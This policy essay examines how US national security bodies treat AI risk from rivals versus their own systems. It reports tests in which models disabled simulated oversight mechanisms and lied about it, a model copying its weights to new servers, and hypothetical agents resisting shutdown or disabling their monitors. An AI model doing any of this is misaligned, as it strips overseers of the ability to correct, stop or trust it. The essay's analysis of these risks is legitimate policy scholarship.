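# How National Security Institutions Weigh AI Risk: Rivals' Systems Against Their Own

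## Two ways AI can endanger a state

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as reading text, recognising objects in a photograph or writing computer code. Soldiers, spies and criminals can use it, so governments treat it as a matter of national security. A country's national security establishment consists of the defence departments, intelligence services, legislative committees and official commissions that assess and respond to security threats. Most of what the US establishment has published about AI concerns other countries, especially China.

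AI can harm a state in two ways. Adversary-driven risk is the risk of harm from what a rival state, group or spy does with AI. Self-inflicted risk is the risk of harm from AI built or used on the state's own side, through error, accident or loss of control.

In an adversary-driven case from August 2025, hackers used an AI tool for data extortion against government bodies, health services and religious institutions. Briefing the Senate's intelligence committee as Director of National Intelligence, Gabbard (2026) cited the operation in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* to illustrate how AI speeds up cyberattacks. The danger can also be self-inflicted, with no enemy involved. For example, an air-defence battery's software could mistake a returning friendly jet for an incoming missile, and the battery could fire on it.

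The dangers from a rival's AI and from a government's own AI call for different remedies. A government can deter a rival, spy on it or deny it computer chips, but it can only address faults in its own software by testing it, limiting what it may do, or sometimes deciding not to use it. These remedies can conflict, because testing takes time that a rival may use to get ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers in a contest to build AI that outperforms people: a rival may win, the contest may set off a war, and people may lose control of what they have built. Strategists know the first two from older arms races, but the third is new to them and self-inflicted.

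Some cases belong to both kinds. Suppose an American company trains a model that, in tests, keeps switching off the software meant to monitor it. The company cannot fix the fault, so it runs the model only on a sealed network. Spies from a rival state then copy the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. The rival runs it outside a sealed network, perhaps without knowing about the fault, and the model escapes its control. Both the rival's theft and the fault in the American model contributed to the danger. The damage might also spread beyond the rival's territory. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for handling AI far beyond human ability, argue that a state which loses control of its AI endangers every other state.

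They also want governments to guard model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. The same protections would hinder a model that tried to copy itself elsewhere, so they address both kinds of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with code and weights as its own, and the model copied them to new servers.

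In war, the two dangers can be hard to tell apart. An enemy who jams or deceives a weapon's sensors can make it fire at the wrong target, and from the ground the result may look just like a software bug. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists human error, malfunctions and coding errors alongside cyberattacks, jamming and decoys. This makes sense for engineers, because the weapon has to cope with all of them, but it makes it harder to tell from the directive how much the department worries about its own mistakes. A rough way to sort such cases is to ask whether the harm would have happened if the adversary had done nothing.

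### A wrong answer, a wrong target, a loss of control

Officials often treat three different kinds of self-inflicted AI failure as one. The most familiar is a tool giving a wrong answer. For example, an intelligence analyst asks a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, to summarise two hundred intercepted messages, and the summary includes a meeting that never took place. Developers can reduce such errors by letting the model look facts up in a database or by training it further, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that no technique yet makes models reliable enough for critical uses. These errors do harm through a person who believes them, so a second person can prevent the harm by checking the answer. Even so, a false summary about a missile launch could do more damage than a stray shell.

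The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", so there may be nobody to stop it from striking the wrong target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that replaced the 2012 text, calls such an accident an "unintended engagement" and sets out precautions against it. The armed services must test these weapons in realistic conditions and give trained operators controls they can understand. A weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or get further input from its operator. In this example the weapon has misread the scene, but its operators can still switch it off.

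Loss of control in the strict sense begins when the people running an AI system can no longer stop it. Suppose a military logistics command uses an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself and operates other software, to keep supplies moving. Officers try to shut it down for repairs, but the agent blocks their access because the shutdown would interrupt supplies.

An AI system can defy its operators without anyone having programmed it to. Training can leave a system with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because training had never distinguished between getting the coin and going there. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to keep itself running, since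 it could not achieve that goal while switched off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests in which researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

The same survey uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, and it treats ordinary unreliability separately. Loss of control would require a system able to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A defence department largely decides the setting, through the networks it connects a system to and the actions it permits. In February 2026 the survey concluded that AI showed early signs of the necessary abilities, though not at the level that loss of control would require.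 This predates the accidents of summer 2026, when agents under test broke into other organisations' computers. Some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the abilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

People can also lose control of AI gradually, without any system resisting them. Hendrycks and colleagues describe armed forces and companies that hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until they depend on the systems too much to turn them off. Specialists call this passive loss of control.

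It is important to distinguish these failures because a remedy for one can be useless against another. The Department of Defense requires that its staff be able to disengage or deactivate an AI system that shows unintended behaviour. That suits a weapon that has misinterpreted its surroundings, but an agent that works to stay on might prevent staff from turning it off. The weapons directive would not cover most such agents anyway, since it excludes autonomous cyber capabilities and all autonomous systems that are not weapons.

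The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found American defence documents using "loss of control" for an enemy taking over a weapon, for lost or stolen information, and for mishaps in air combat. The 2012 weapons directive warned of losing control of a system "to unauthorized parties". An official used to such texts may take the phrase to mean theft.

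A Senate bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that a system behaving contrary to its instructions could qualify. Read literally, the definition would cover the analyst's faulty summary. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on spotting such events from open sources, a policy practitioner calls the concept "poorly defined to date"; a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails technically counts as loss of control.

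The more careful definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss must be irreversible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans have lost the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio's survey requires that control be impossible or nearly impossible to recover. Stix and colleagues prefer a scale that runs from deviations people can contain fairly easily, through "bounded" events that cause great damage and are hard to contain, to the permanent and maximal catastrophe of human extinction.

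For judging governments, loss of control is best defined as a situation in which an AI system acts against the will of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. This middle definition excludes errors such as a bad summary or a misdirected missile, but it does not require a global catastrophe.

### What each institution is for

A defence department buys weapons, decides where to use them and writes its own rules for both. This makes it the most likely source of self-inflicted harm and also the body best placed to prevent it.

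The intelligence community is the group of agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, that gathers information and judges threats. Its work serves the president, the cabinet, policymakers and the armed forces, according to *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from ODNI, the office that oversees the agencies. The agencies advise these people but do not decide policy. Each year they publish a threat assessment, an official judgement of which dangers the country faces, how likely they are and how soon they may come.

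In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues) for AI that performs as well as people on most intellectual tasks. The commission is an advisory body that Congress set up to study and report back. It can hold hearings and make proposals, but it cannot give orders or fund programs, so its influence depends on whether others take up its proposals.

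Congressional committees, made up of elected members, question agency heads in hearings such as Gabbard's. They also draft laws and budgets that bind everyone else once the full Congress passes them.

These differences affect how much one can infer from what an institution leaves out. A commission whose mandate is China can do its job without discussing America's own software, but the same omission is harder to excuse in a department that is about to put that software into its own command posts.

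### From a word to a rule

Officials can mention a danger without acting on it, so one can judge how seriously an institution takes a risk by whether it names the risk, assesses it, assigns and funds responsibility for managing it, and limits its own conduct because of it.

A document names the risk from a state's own AI if it describes harm from that AI as a danger separate from what rivals may do, even in a single sentence. Gabbard met this standard with one sentence to the Senate about the need for humans to stay in control of machines.

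Assessing a risk means judging how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it could happen. Before the first atomic bomb test, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what level of risk would be acceptable. Compton set the limit at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the risk below that.

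Nobody can yet calculate the odds of losing control of an AI system that way. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, instead adapts a method from the Cold War, when American analysts tracked signs of attack such as troop deployments and arms build-ups. The report lists seven warning signs in AI behaviour, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sets out a scale from 0 to 5. At level 1 the signs appear only in research or controlled tests, at level 2 they appear in isolated incidents in live use, and at level 5 the means of control have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

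An intelligence agency that placed its own country's systems on such a scale every year would pass the second step. It would first have to get past the definition of an "indicator", which the 2021 edition of the US military's dictionary ties to the intention or capability "of an adversary", excluding a country's own software. The think tank concedes that there is no hard evidence yet that AI could lead to loss of control, but argues that even a five percent chance of the worst case should make it a national priority.

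Ownership means that a particular office answers for the risk and has money to work on it. The weapons directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing test standards, with particular attention to unintended engagements. A budget line for that testing would complete the office's ownership of the risk. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make the Department of Energy responsible for evaluating how likely loss-of-control incidents are, if Congress passes it.

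A risk constrains an institution only if it can stop or change something the institution wants to do. The Department of Defense directive meets this condition by requiring three senior officials to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before the forces receive it, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. Compton's limit also met it, since a worse calculation would have counted against the test. Rules that apply only to others do not. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires AI developers to report incidents that include loss of control, but it leaves open how a government treats its own systems.

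A document can pass the first step and fail all the rest. A strategy paper might state that humans must always remain in control of AI without estimating the danger, putting an office in charge, requesting money or delaying any programme. A document's result can also depend on the risk. The weapons directive does well on missiles that hit the wrong target but offers little on agents that resist shutdown, so a single mark for "AI safety" would hide the difference.

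The test relies on public documents, which is a serious weakness because armed forces and intelligence agencies do much of their work in secret. A classified study of loss of control may exist, so "not assessed" on the second step can only mean that the body has published no assessment. Secrecy also covers work on rivals, but it probably distorts the two sides of the comparison unequally. Countries especially want to hide the faults of their own weapons from enemies, so public papers may understate self-inflicted risk more than the threat from abroad. Secrecy is less of a problem at the binding step, because a rule that contractors and program offices must follow is hard to hide, and the Pentagon cleared its weapons directive for public release.

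## The National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

In 2018 Congress used the annual defence authorisation law to create the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body with 15 commissioners. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose them, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. Several others worked for companies that sell computing to the government. Safra Catz headed Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google.

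Congress directed the commission to recommend ways of advancing AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. NSCAI's *Preface* to the final report lists nine subjects that Congress wanted it to examine. National competitiveness comes first and the means of keeping a technological advantage second. The list also covers self-inflicted risk, with "potential risks of military use" sixth and ethical concerns seventh. Congress defined AI broadly enough to include any artificial system that does tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", which could cover the agents at the centre of today's worries about loss of control.

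The commission worked mostly in the open, holding five public plenary sessions and posting more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. Its interim report of November 2019 set out seven principles for the American debate on military AI, including making global leadership in AI a national security priority and keeping academic research open (Breaking Defense, 2019). Both halves of the mandate were thus present early on, but the staff clearly saw keeping the American lead as the main one. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Bajraktari described the mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI.

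### A strategy for winning

The commissioners approved their final report unanimously and submitted it to Congress and the president on 1 March 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report is 756 pages long. The eight chapters of Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", cover threats, warfare, intelligence, government staff, testing and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", has eight more chapters, on subjects including research, immigration, patents, computer chips and export controls.

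NSCAI's *Final Report* argues in its executive summary that AI gives an advantage in any field and that each advance helps produce the next, so whoever moves first gains a lot. It warns that China could overtake the United States as the world's leader in AI within a decade (p. 7), and that the American armed forces could lose their technical edge in the same period unless they adopt AI faster (p. 9). It also argues that people cannot keep up with attacks at machine speed, so a country that defends itself without AI invites disaster. If all of this is right, the biggest mistake the United States could make is to move too slowly.

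The commission therefore recommended that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies be "AI-ready" by 2025. The Pentagon would need common digital infrastructure, a trained workforce and faster purchasing, then new ways of fighting and a network to connect the forces (pp. 9–10). It would also have to get rid of weapons unsuited to AI-enabled warfare. The commission wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026 (p. 12).

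In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion they wanted for research "a modest down payment". They asked for perhaps another $35 billion to revive American chipmaking, because a single plant 110 miles across the water from China made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. They expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow.

Both documents use the language of winning. The government "must embrace the AI competition and organize to win it" (p. 11), and Schmidt and Work wrote that "we must win" the part of that competition that intensifies the rivalry with China. They also left room for shared projects with partners, such as finding vaccines. A critical article in *The Nation*, *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, linked the report's warm reception in government to a belief, already held by senior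 officials of both parties, that America is in a long struggle with China for supremacy and may lose.

### Confidence in the machines

The commission took the failures of American systems seriously and gave them their own chapter, most of which is good. The opening argument is odd, though. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, chapter 7 of the report, argues that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not fund them. The first harm it attributes to unreliable AI is therefore that the country will end up with less AI. It discusses catching flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters" only later, under the heading of accountability.

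The technical diagnosis has held up well. AI systems are often brittle, meaning they work within the range of situations they were trained on but fail just outside it, and it is hard to tell beforehand where that range ends. Software that recognises tanks in desert photographs may miss them in snow. A footnote acknowledges that scientists understand the limits of AI systems, including why, when and how they fail, less well than those of ordinary software or of people. People add errors of their own by trusting machines too much in some settings and too little in others.

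The commissioners concluded from this that the Pentagon's traditional testing could not give enough assurance and that it would need "an entirely new type" (p. 137). They wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life, with updated physical and simulated test ranges. They also wanted systems to check their own inputs and outputs, and software to monitor each component for anomalies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that sets technical standards, should supply measures of performance, they said. The commissioners recommended that each security department and armed service appoint a full-time senior official for responsible AI. At the time, only the Department of Defense had a dedicated lead.

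The chapter also raises the right question: "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence?" Compton had set a number for the first atomic test, but the commissioners left each department to choose its own threshold, under pressure to be ready by 2025.

### Weapons and a ban

In Chapter 4 of its report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, NSCAI judges that autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if they are properly designed and tested and a human authorises their use (p. 92). It also judges that existing Pentagon procedures can ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe and reliable, but it sees little evidence that rivals have equally rigorous procedures. The commission does not support a global ban on these weapons.

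The commissioners thought that once a commander has authorised strikes on a group of targets, the weapon may carry out the remaining steps without human approval for each one. Checks should be more frequent in a changing city than under water or in space (p. 93). They argued that if every step needed approval, commanders might turn to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

The second judgment fits badly with chapter 7. If the old testing cannot show that an AI system will do what it should, it is hard to see how existing procedures can ensure safe and reliable weapons. Chapter 4 does refer readers to chapter 7 for how testing must adapt, so the charitable reading is that the Pentagon's procedures are sound and lack only the right testing methods. That is still a large gap, because an approval process cannot catch a fault that no available test reveals.

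Most of the danger described in chapter 4 comes from abroad. The commissioners warned that states might rush untested systems into service, and that designs might favour speed at the expense of time for human oversight (p. 95). They put this warning under the judgment about America's competitors, although their executive summary urges American forces to adopt AI faster because humans cannot keep pace. They also wrote that the United States "cannot assume" that other countries will test their weapons properly (p. 97). But the causes of accidental escalation listed on the same page apply to every country: systems that do not perform as intended, untried interactions between opposing machines, and people or machines that misread a signal.

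The commission gave several reasons for rejecting a ban on autonomous weapons (p. 96). States had not agreed on how to define them. Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which no state would allow. Russia and China would probably sign and cheat, so the treaty would restrain only countries that keep their word, and it might split the United States from allies who joined. The commission left open narrower, verifiable agreements and wanted research into ways of verifying them.

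The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* reported this refusal alongside doubts among human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. Critics writing in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, acknowledged that the commission had identified the sources of risk. But they argued that the same unpredictability also endangers civilians, since the user of such a weapon does not choose the specific target, and that the commission should have explored this danger in more depth.

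### Nuclear launch

The commission's firmest limit on American conduct concerns nuclear weapons. It wanted the government to state publicly that only humans may authorise their use, to include this in the next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), and to press Russia and China to say the same (p. 98). The reasoning is that a country has more reason to automate its launch decisions if it fears a rival has done so, and a shared promise could ease that fear. Russia reportedly once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authority, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to make the commitment (p. 99).

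The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify this promise either. They considered that a strong reason against a treaty on autonomous weapons, but thought the nuclear promise could still be stabilising. The two positions are consistent because a Russian violation would have different consequences in each case. If Russia broke a nuclear pledge, the United States would have given up nothing, since it would still want a human to make its own launch decisions. If Russia broke a ban on autonomous weapons, American forces would face weapons that they had renounced.

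The limit covers only the decision to launch, so AI could still be used in the steps before it. In a footnote to the chapter, NSCAI favoured using AI for early warning and for combining data from several sensors, partly to eliminate false alarms. This may well work, but a president who has minutes to decide depends on what the warning system shows, and NSCAI warned in chapter 7 that people over-trust machines.

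### Systems that resist control

The report is weakest on loss of control in the strict sense. Its overview of the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, has a heading on more general AI and describes the systems of the day as having "narrow and deep competencies", fundamentally different from human abilities. The five recommendations in chapter 4 and the five areas in chapter 7 deal with systems that break or misread a scene, or that people misuse.

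In a footnote, the commissioners wrote that monitoring software needs its own protection because it could give spies and saboteurs a new way in. They had foreign agents in mind, whereas in the tests that Bengio's survey describes, the supervised model disabled the oversight mechanism.

It would be unfair to make too much of this. In early 2021 the striking new development was a program that could write a page of convincing prose, and no one was putting AI agents in charge of long tasks on military networks. Still, Congress had asked about the future evolution of AI, and the commission was willing to forecast a decade ahead when the subject was China.

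### Where the report passes the test

The report clearly names the risks of wrong answers and wrong targets, which is the first step. At the second step, assessing the risk, it treats rivals and American systems differently. It gives a timescale and a trend for the danger from China. For AI-enabled weapons, a table in Chapter 4 usefully lists strategic risks, including accidental escalation and unpredictable behavior, and gives a remedy for each, but it doesn't yet assess them because it gives no likelihoods or dates (pp. 97–98).

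The third step requires an owner and money. The commission proposed responsible-AI officials, the standards institute and the Pentagon's testers as owners, and it called for more research spending on testing. As an advisory body, it could only make proposals. But it chose what to put before the president, and the chair's letter includes figures for chips and research and does not mention testing.

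The nuclear recommendation comes closest to passing the fourth step. The commission wanted the United States to bind itself first. If Russia and China refused to follow, the commission recommended an international pressure campaign and did not suggest that the United States withdraw its promise. But the promise restated existing policy, so it would not have stopped anything the Pentagon planned to do. The executive summary sets a 2025 deadline for military readiness with no comparable constraint and names no test result that would justify missing it.

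### What became law or policy

Congress had already adopted a number of the commission's earlier proposals in the defence act for 2021 when the final report came out, as the report's preface records. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 then provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing, slightly more than the commission had asked for. Such incentives had many other backers, and Congress had authorised them, without funding them, before the final report. The government had not met the commission's target for research funding by May 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators was still recommending that it reach $32 billion a year.

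The United States adopted the nuclear recommendation almost completely. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Testing moved more slowly. Two years after the commission found that AI needs a new kind of testing, the National Academies took up the finding in *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study for the Air Force. The Department of Defense published *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for tests during development, in February 2025. It tells testers to look at emergent behaviour, which nobody designed in, and at whether operators trust a system as much as it deserves. A month later the think tank CNAS (2025) was still calling for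 testing that could keep pace with the technology. The Pentagon was supposed to be AI-ready by 2025, but the methods for testing its AI were still being developed that year.

### The Special Competitive Studies Project

The commission closed in 2021, and Schmidt founded a private non-profit, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), to carry on its work. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, runs it. In January 2025 SCSP addressed a series of memos to the incoming president.

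SCSP's *Intelligence Community (IC)* sets five objectives for the agencies: more spying on foreign technology, a proper home for intelligence from public sources, closer work with allies and industry, more ways to retaliate against hostile states, and a workforce with technical skills. It assumes that AI will become essential to national security decisions within one presidential term. SCSP considers "self-imposed red tape" the biggest obstacle to faster use of AI in the agencies and says their leaders should eliminate cumbersome approval processes. Some of those processes are surely pointless, but others may be where someone asks chapter 7's question about how much confidence is enough, and the memo offers no way to tell them apart.

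SCSP does want the National Security Agency to harden American models against foreign interference and espionage. It also wants the agencies to develop covert ways to disrupt adversaries' AI. It proposes a yearly comparison of American and foreign technology to find gaps in competitiveness, and the agencies would brief the results to Congress and the public alongside the annual threat assessment. The comparison could also cover the reliability of American systems, but SCSP does not ask for that.

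A companion memo, SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), goes further than the commission did. Two months earlier, the U.S.-China commission had recommended one Manhattan Project-style programme. SCSP wanted several in parallel, with a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general's command. It also wanted the National Security Council to prepare options to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" hostile AGI. The memo's defensive measures cover export controls, theft, sabotage and the protection of model weights. It also mentions international norms to reduce global risks, which could in principle extend to loss of control. It does not discuss an American AGI that its operators cannot correct, and it mentions "controllable" AGI only when describing a research institute in Beijing.

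The memo cites the commission's report for a page on threats from rival nations but does not take up its chapter on justified confidence. At six pages, the memo had to leave things out, and its subject line is about winning.

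## The US-China Commission's call for a Manhattan Project

SCSP's plan for several parallel AGI programmes expanded on a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an older body with a narrower job. Congress created the commission in October 2000, the same month President Clinton signed the law that made normal trade with China permanent. According to the overview page of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), the commission's mandate is to investigate what trade and economic ties with China mean for American security, report to Congress every year, and recommend new laws or administrative action.

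Congress is free to ignore the commission's advice. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission heard 50 witnesses at six public hearings in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025). One hearing was titled "Made in China 2025—Who is Winning?"

News readers can easily confuse the commission with Congress. A week after the commission published its 2024 report, *US Congress Eyes Manhattan-Style Project to Lead AGI Development* (Valverde, 2024) reported that Congress was considering such a project, when the commission had only suggested it to Congress.

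### The recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission released its 2024 report on 19 November with 32 recommendations, six of them on emerging technology. The AGI recommendation headed the list, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens with the recommendation that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it (p. 171). The original Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

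The commission also asked for broad authority for the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the funding to do so, at "a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Congress normally funds agencies one year at a time, so multiyear contracts would give companies more reason to build data centres that take several years to pay off. Its second request was for the secretary of defence to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing.

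The recommendation specifies no budget, lead agency or date. The commissioners did define AGI, but their definition sets two different standards. It covers systems "as good as or better than" human capabilities in all cognitive domains, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matched a competent accountant, nurse and programmer would meet the first standard but not the second. This is a real defect in a programme whose whole purpose is to acquire AGI, because nobody could say when it had succeeded.

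### What a DX rating does

The rating belongs to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which is based on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A company that receives a government order marked "rated" must generally accept it and deliver it ahead of commercial work. Most rated military orders are DO, the lower of two grades. DX orders take priority over both DO and unrated orders. Companies must also pass the rating on to their own suppliers.

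If a factory that makes electrical transformers cannot fill all its orders on time, it fills a DX-rated order for an AI data centre first, a DO-rated order for a naval radar station second and an unrated order from a shopping centre last.

The secretary of defence or the deputy secretary decides which programmes deserve DX, and they usually reserve it for a few urgent ones, such as the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq in 2007. An "ecosystem" is much broader, and chips, memory, cooling equipment and gas turbines could all qualify. Because DX orders rank equally, each new one slightly reduces the advantage of the programmes that already hold the rating.

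The rating would determine who gets hardware first. The commissioners did not propose similar priority for computing power or staff for the people who would have to test what the programme built.

### What the report found out about China

The Commission's call for a race raises the question of whether any other country is racing. The chapter's AI section (pp. 180–206) is mostly well documented, and it does show that the Chinese government badly wants to do well in AI. In May 2017 Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, a defeat that Chinese commentators called a "Sputnik moment". Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to lead the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang announced an "AI+" initiative to spread the technology through the economy.

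The commission cited an estimate that Chinese state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 had passed $150 billion. Beijing aimed to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, 119 were directly related to AI, and the largest group of those was for autonomous vehicles.

The chapter fairly clearly places the United States ahead. It puts Chinese chipmakers about five years behind in mass production of leading-edge logic chips. American companies were assembling tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, a scale that two analysts quoted in the chapter considered largely out of reach for Chinese firms. Joe Tsai, the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, thought Chinese AI was at least two years behind. But some analysts rated two Chinese models about level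 with GPT-4 by June 2024. The commission itself judged that China was having "mixed success".

None of this is evidence about AGI, and the term does not appear in those 27 pages. A state can want better factories, better drones and a bigger cloud industry without trying to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. To show a race to AGI, the commissioners would have needed more specific evidence, such as a directive setting AGI as the goal or a secret laboratory with an outsized share of the country's chips.

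The commissioners knew what a crash programme looks like, because their chapter mentions Project 596, the national effort that gave China an atomic bomb in 1964. The Chinese AI development they describe in 2024 is more scattered and hard to recognise as such a programme. About 50 companies were developing models, and Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, complained that there were "too many" and that they wasted computing power. The state was spreading new data centres across poor western provinces, partly to help those regions develop. Companies had to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their chatbots would refuse to answer, about half of them concerning political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

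### Garrison Lovely's critique

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist then writing a book about the race to build superintelligence, published a critique on the day the report appeared. He called the evidence threadbare. In almost 800 pages he found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, reached much the same conclusion and suggested that someone had inserted the recommendation into a finished report.

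The commission's definition of AGI offers weak evidence of a late insertion. Hyperdimensional and MeriTalk both quoted it as describing systems that would "usurp" the sharpest human minds, but the commission's chapter now has "surpass". Presumably someone corrected the word after publication, though an editor would probably have caught such a slip in the first recommendation of the year.

Lovely also looked at the 2017 plan, which hawks often cite. Its target was an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, about $140 billion at the exchange rate the commission uses. That is close to what market forecasters in 2024 expected China's AI industry to reach anyway, and it is a modest goal for a country supposedly about to build superhuman AI. He also pointed to signs of Chinese caution. A July 2024 party document had persuaded Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, that worries about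 AI safety had reached the top leadership.

He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The Soviets turned out to have four, while the Americans had dozens. The comparison is a fair warning about how such claims spread, but claims about AI are harder to check. Intelligence agencies could count missiles, but they cannot tell from a photograph of a data centre what its owners are training.

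Some of his other complaints matter less. The commissioners wrote of "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors are embarrassing and suggest that nobody with technical knowledge read the draft, but the commissioners could still be right that AGI would change the balance of power.

The best objection to Lovely is that he looked for China's intentions in public documents. A plan from 2017 predates ChatGPT by five years, and a government that changed its mind in 2023 might not have announced it. But Lovely argued that the commission should have shown its evidence if it had any, not that China wasn't racing. That seems right, because a body that asks Congress for a wartime effort has the burden of proof.

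### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, made the public case for the project. He was also an adviser at the time to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. He told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. Lovely asked him for the evidence and got no reply.

Helberg also argued that the countries first to exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. The chapter opens with the same point (p. 169). This argument is stronger than his first because it does not depend on what China is doing. If AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, the United States has a reason to want it even if China does not.

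But the second argument only supports acquiring AGI, while the commission asked for a programme to race for it. The case for speed depends on the first claim. If the nearest rival is two years behind and focused on factory robots, the United States can take time for testing and still reach AGI first. Whether racing would be wise against a rival that was racing flat out is a separate question.

Later research has mostly contradicted Helberg's first claim. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, found that "race to AGI" is a Washington phrase, while discussion in Beijing is less abstract and focuses on economic and industrial uses. RAND's researchers expected China to remain at least a close second to the United States. Chan (2026), a specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve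 AGI" but to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many industries.

This evidence concerns the Chinese government, not Chinese companies. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that his aim is AGI. A Chinese firm could build it without a state programme, and the state could then take over the result. There may therefore be a race between companies, with the Communist Party watching, but the commission did not make that case either.

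### Safety, alignment and control

The AI pages of the 2024 chapter do not contain the phrase "loss of control". The word "alignment" appears earlier in the chapter, but in a sentence about the Communist Party keeping research in line with its own priorities (p. 176). Safety gets some attention, but nearly always as a subject of diplomacy or as a Chinese problem.

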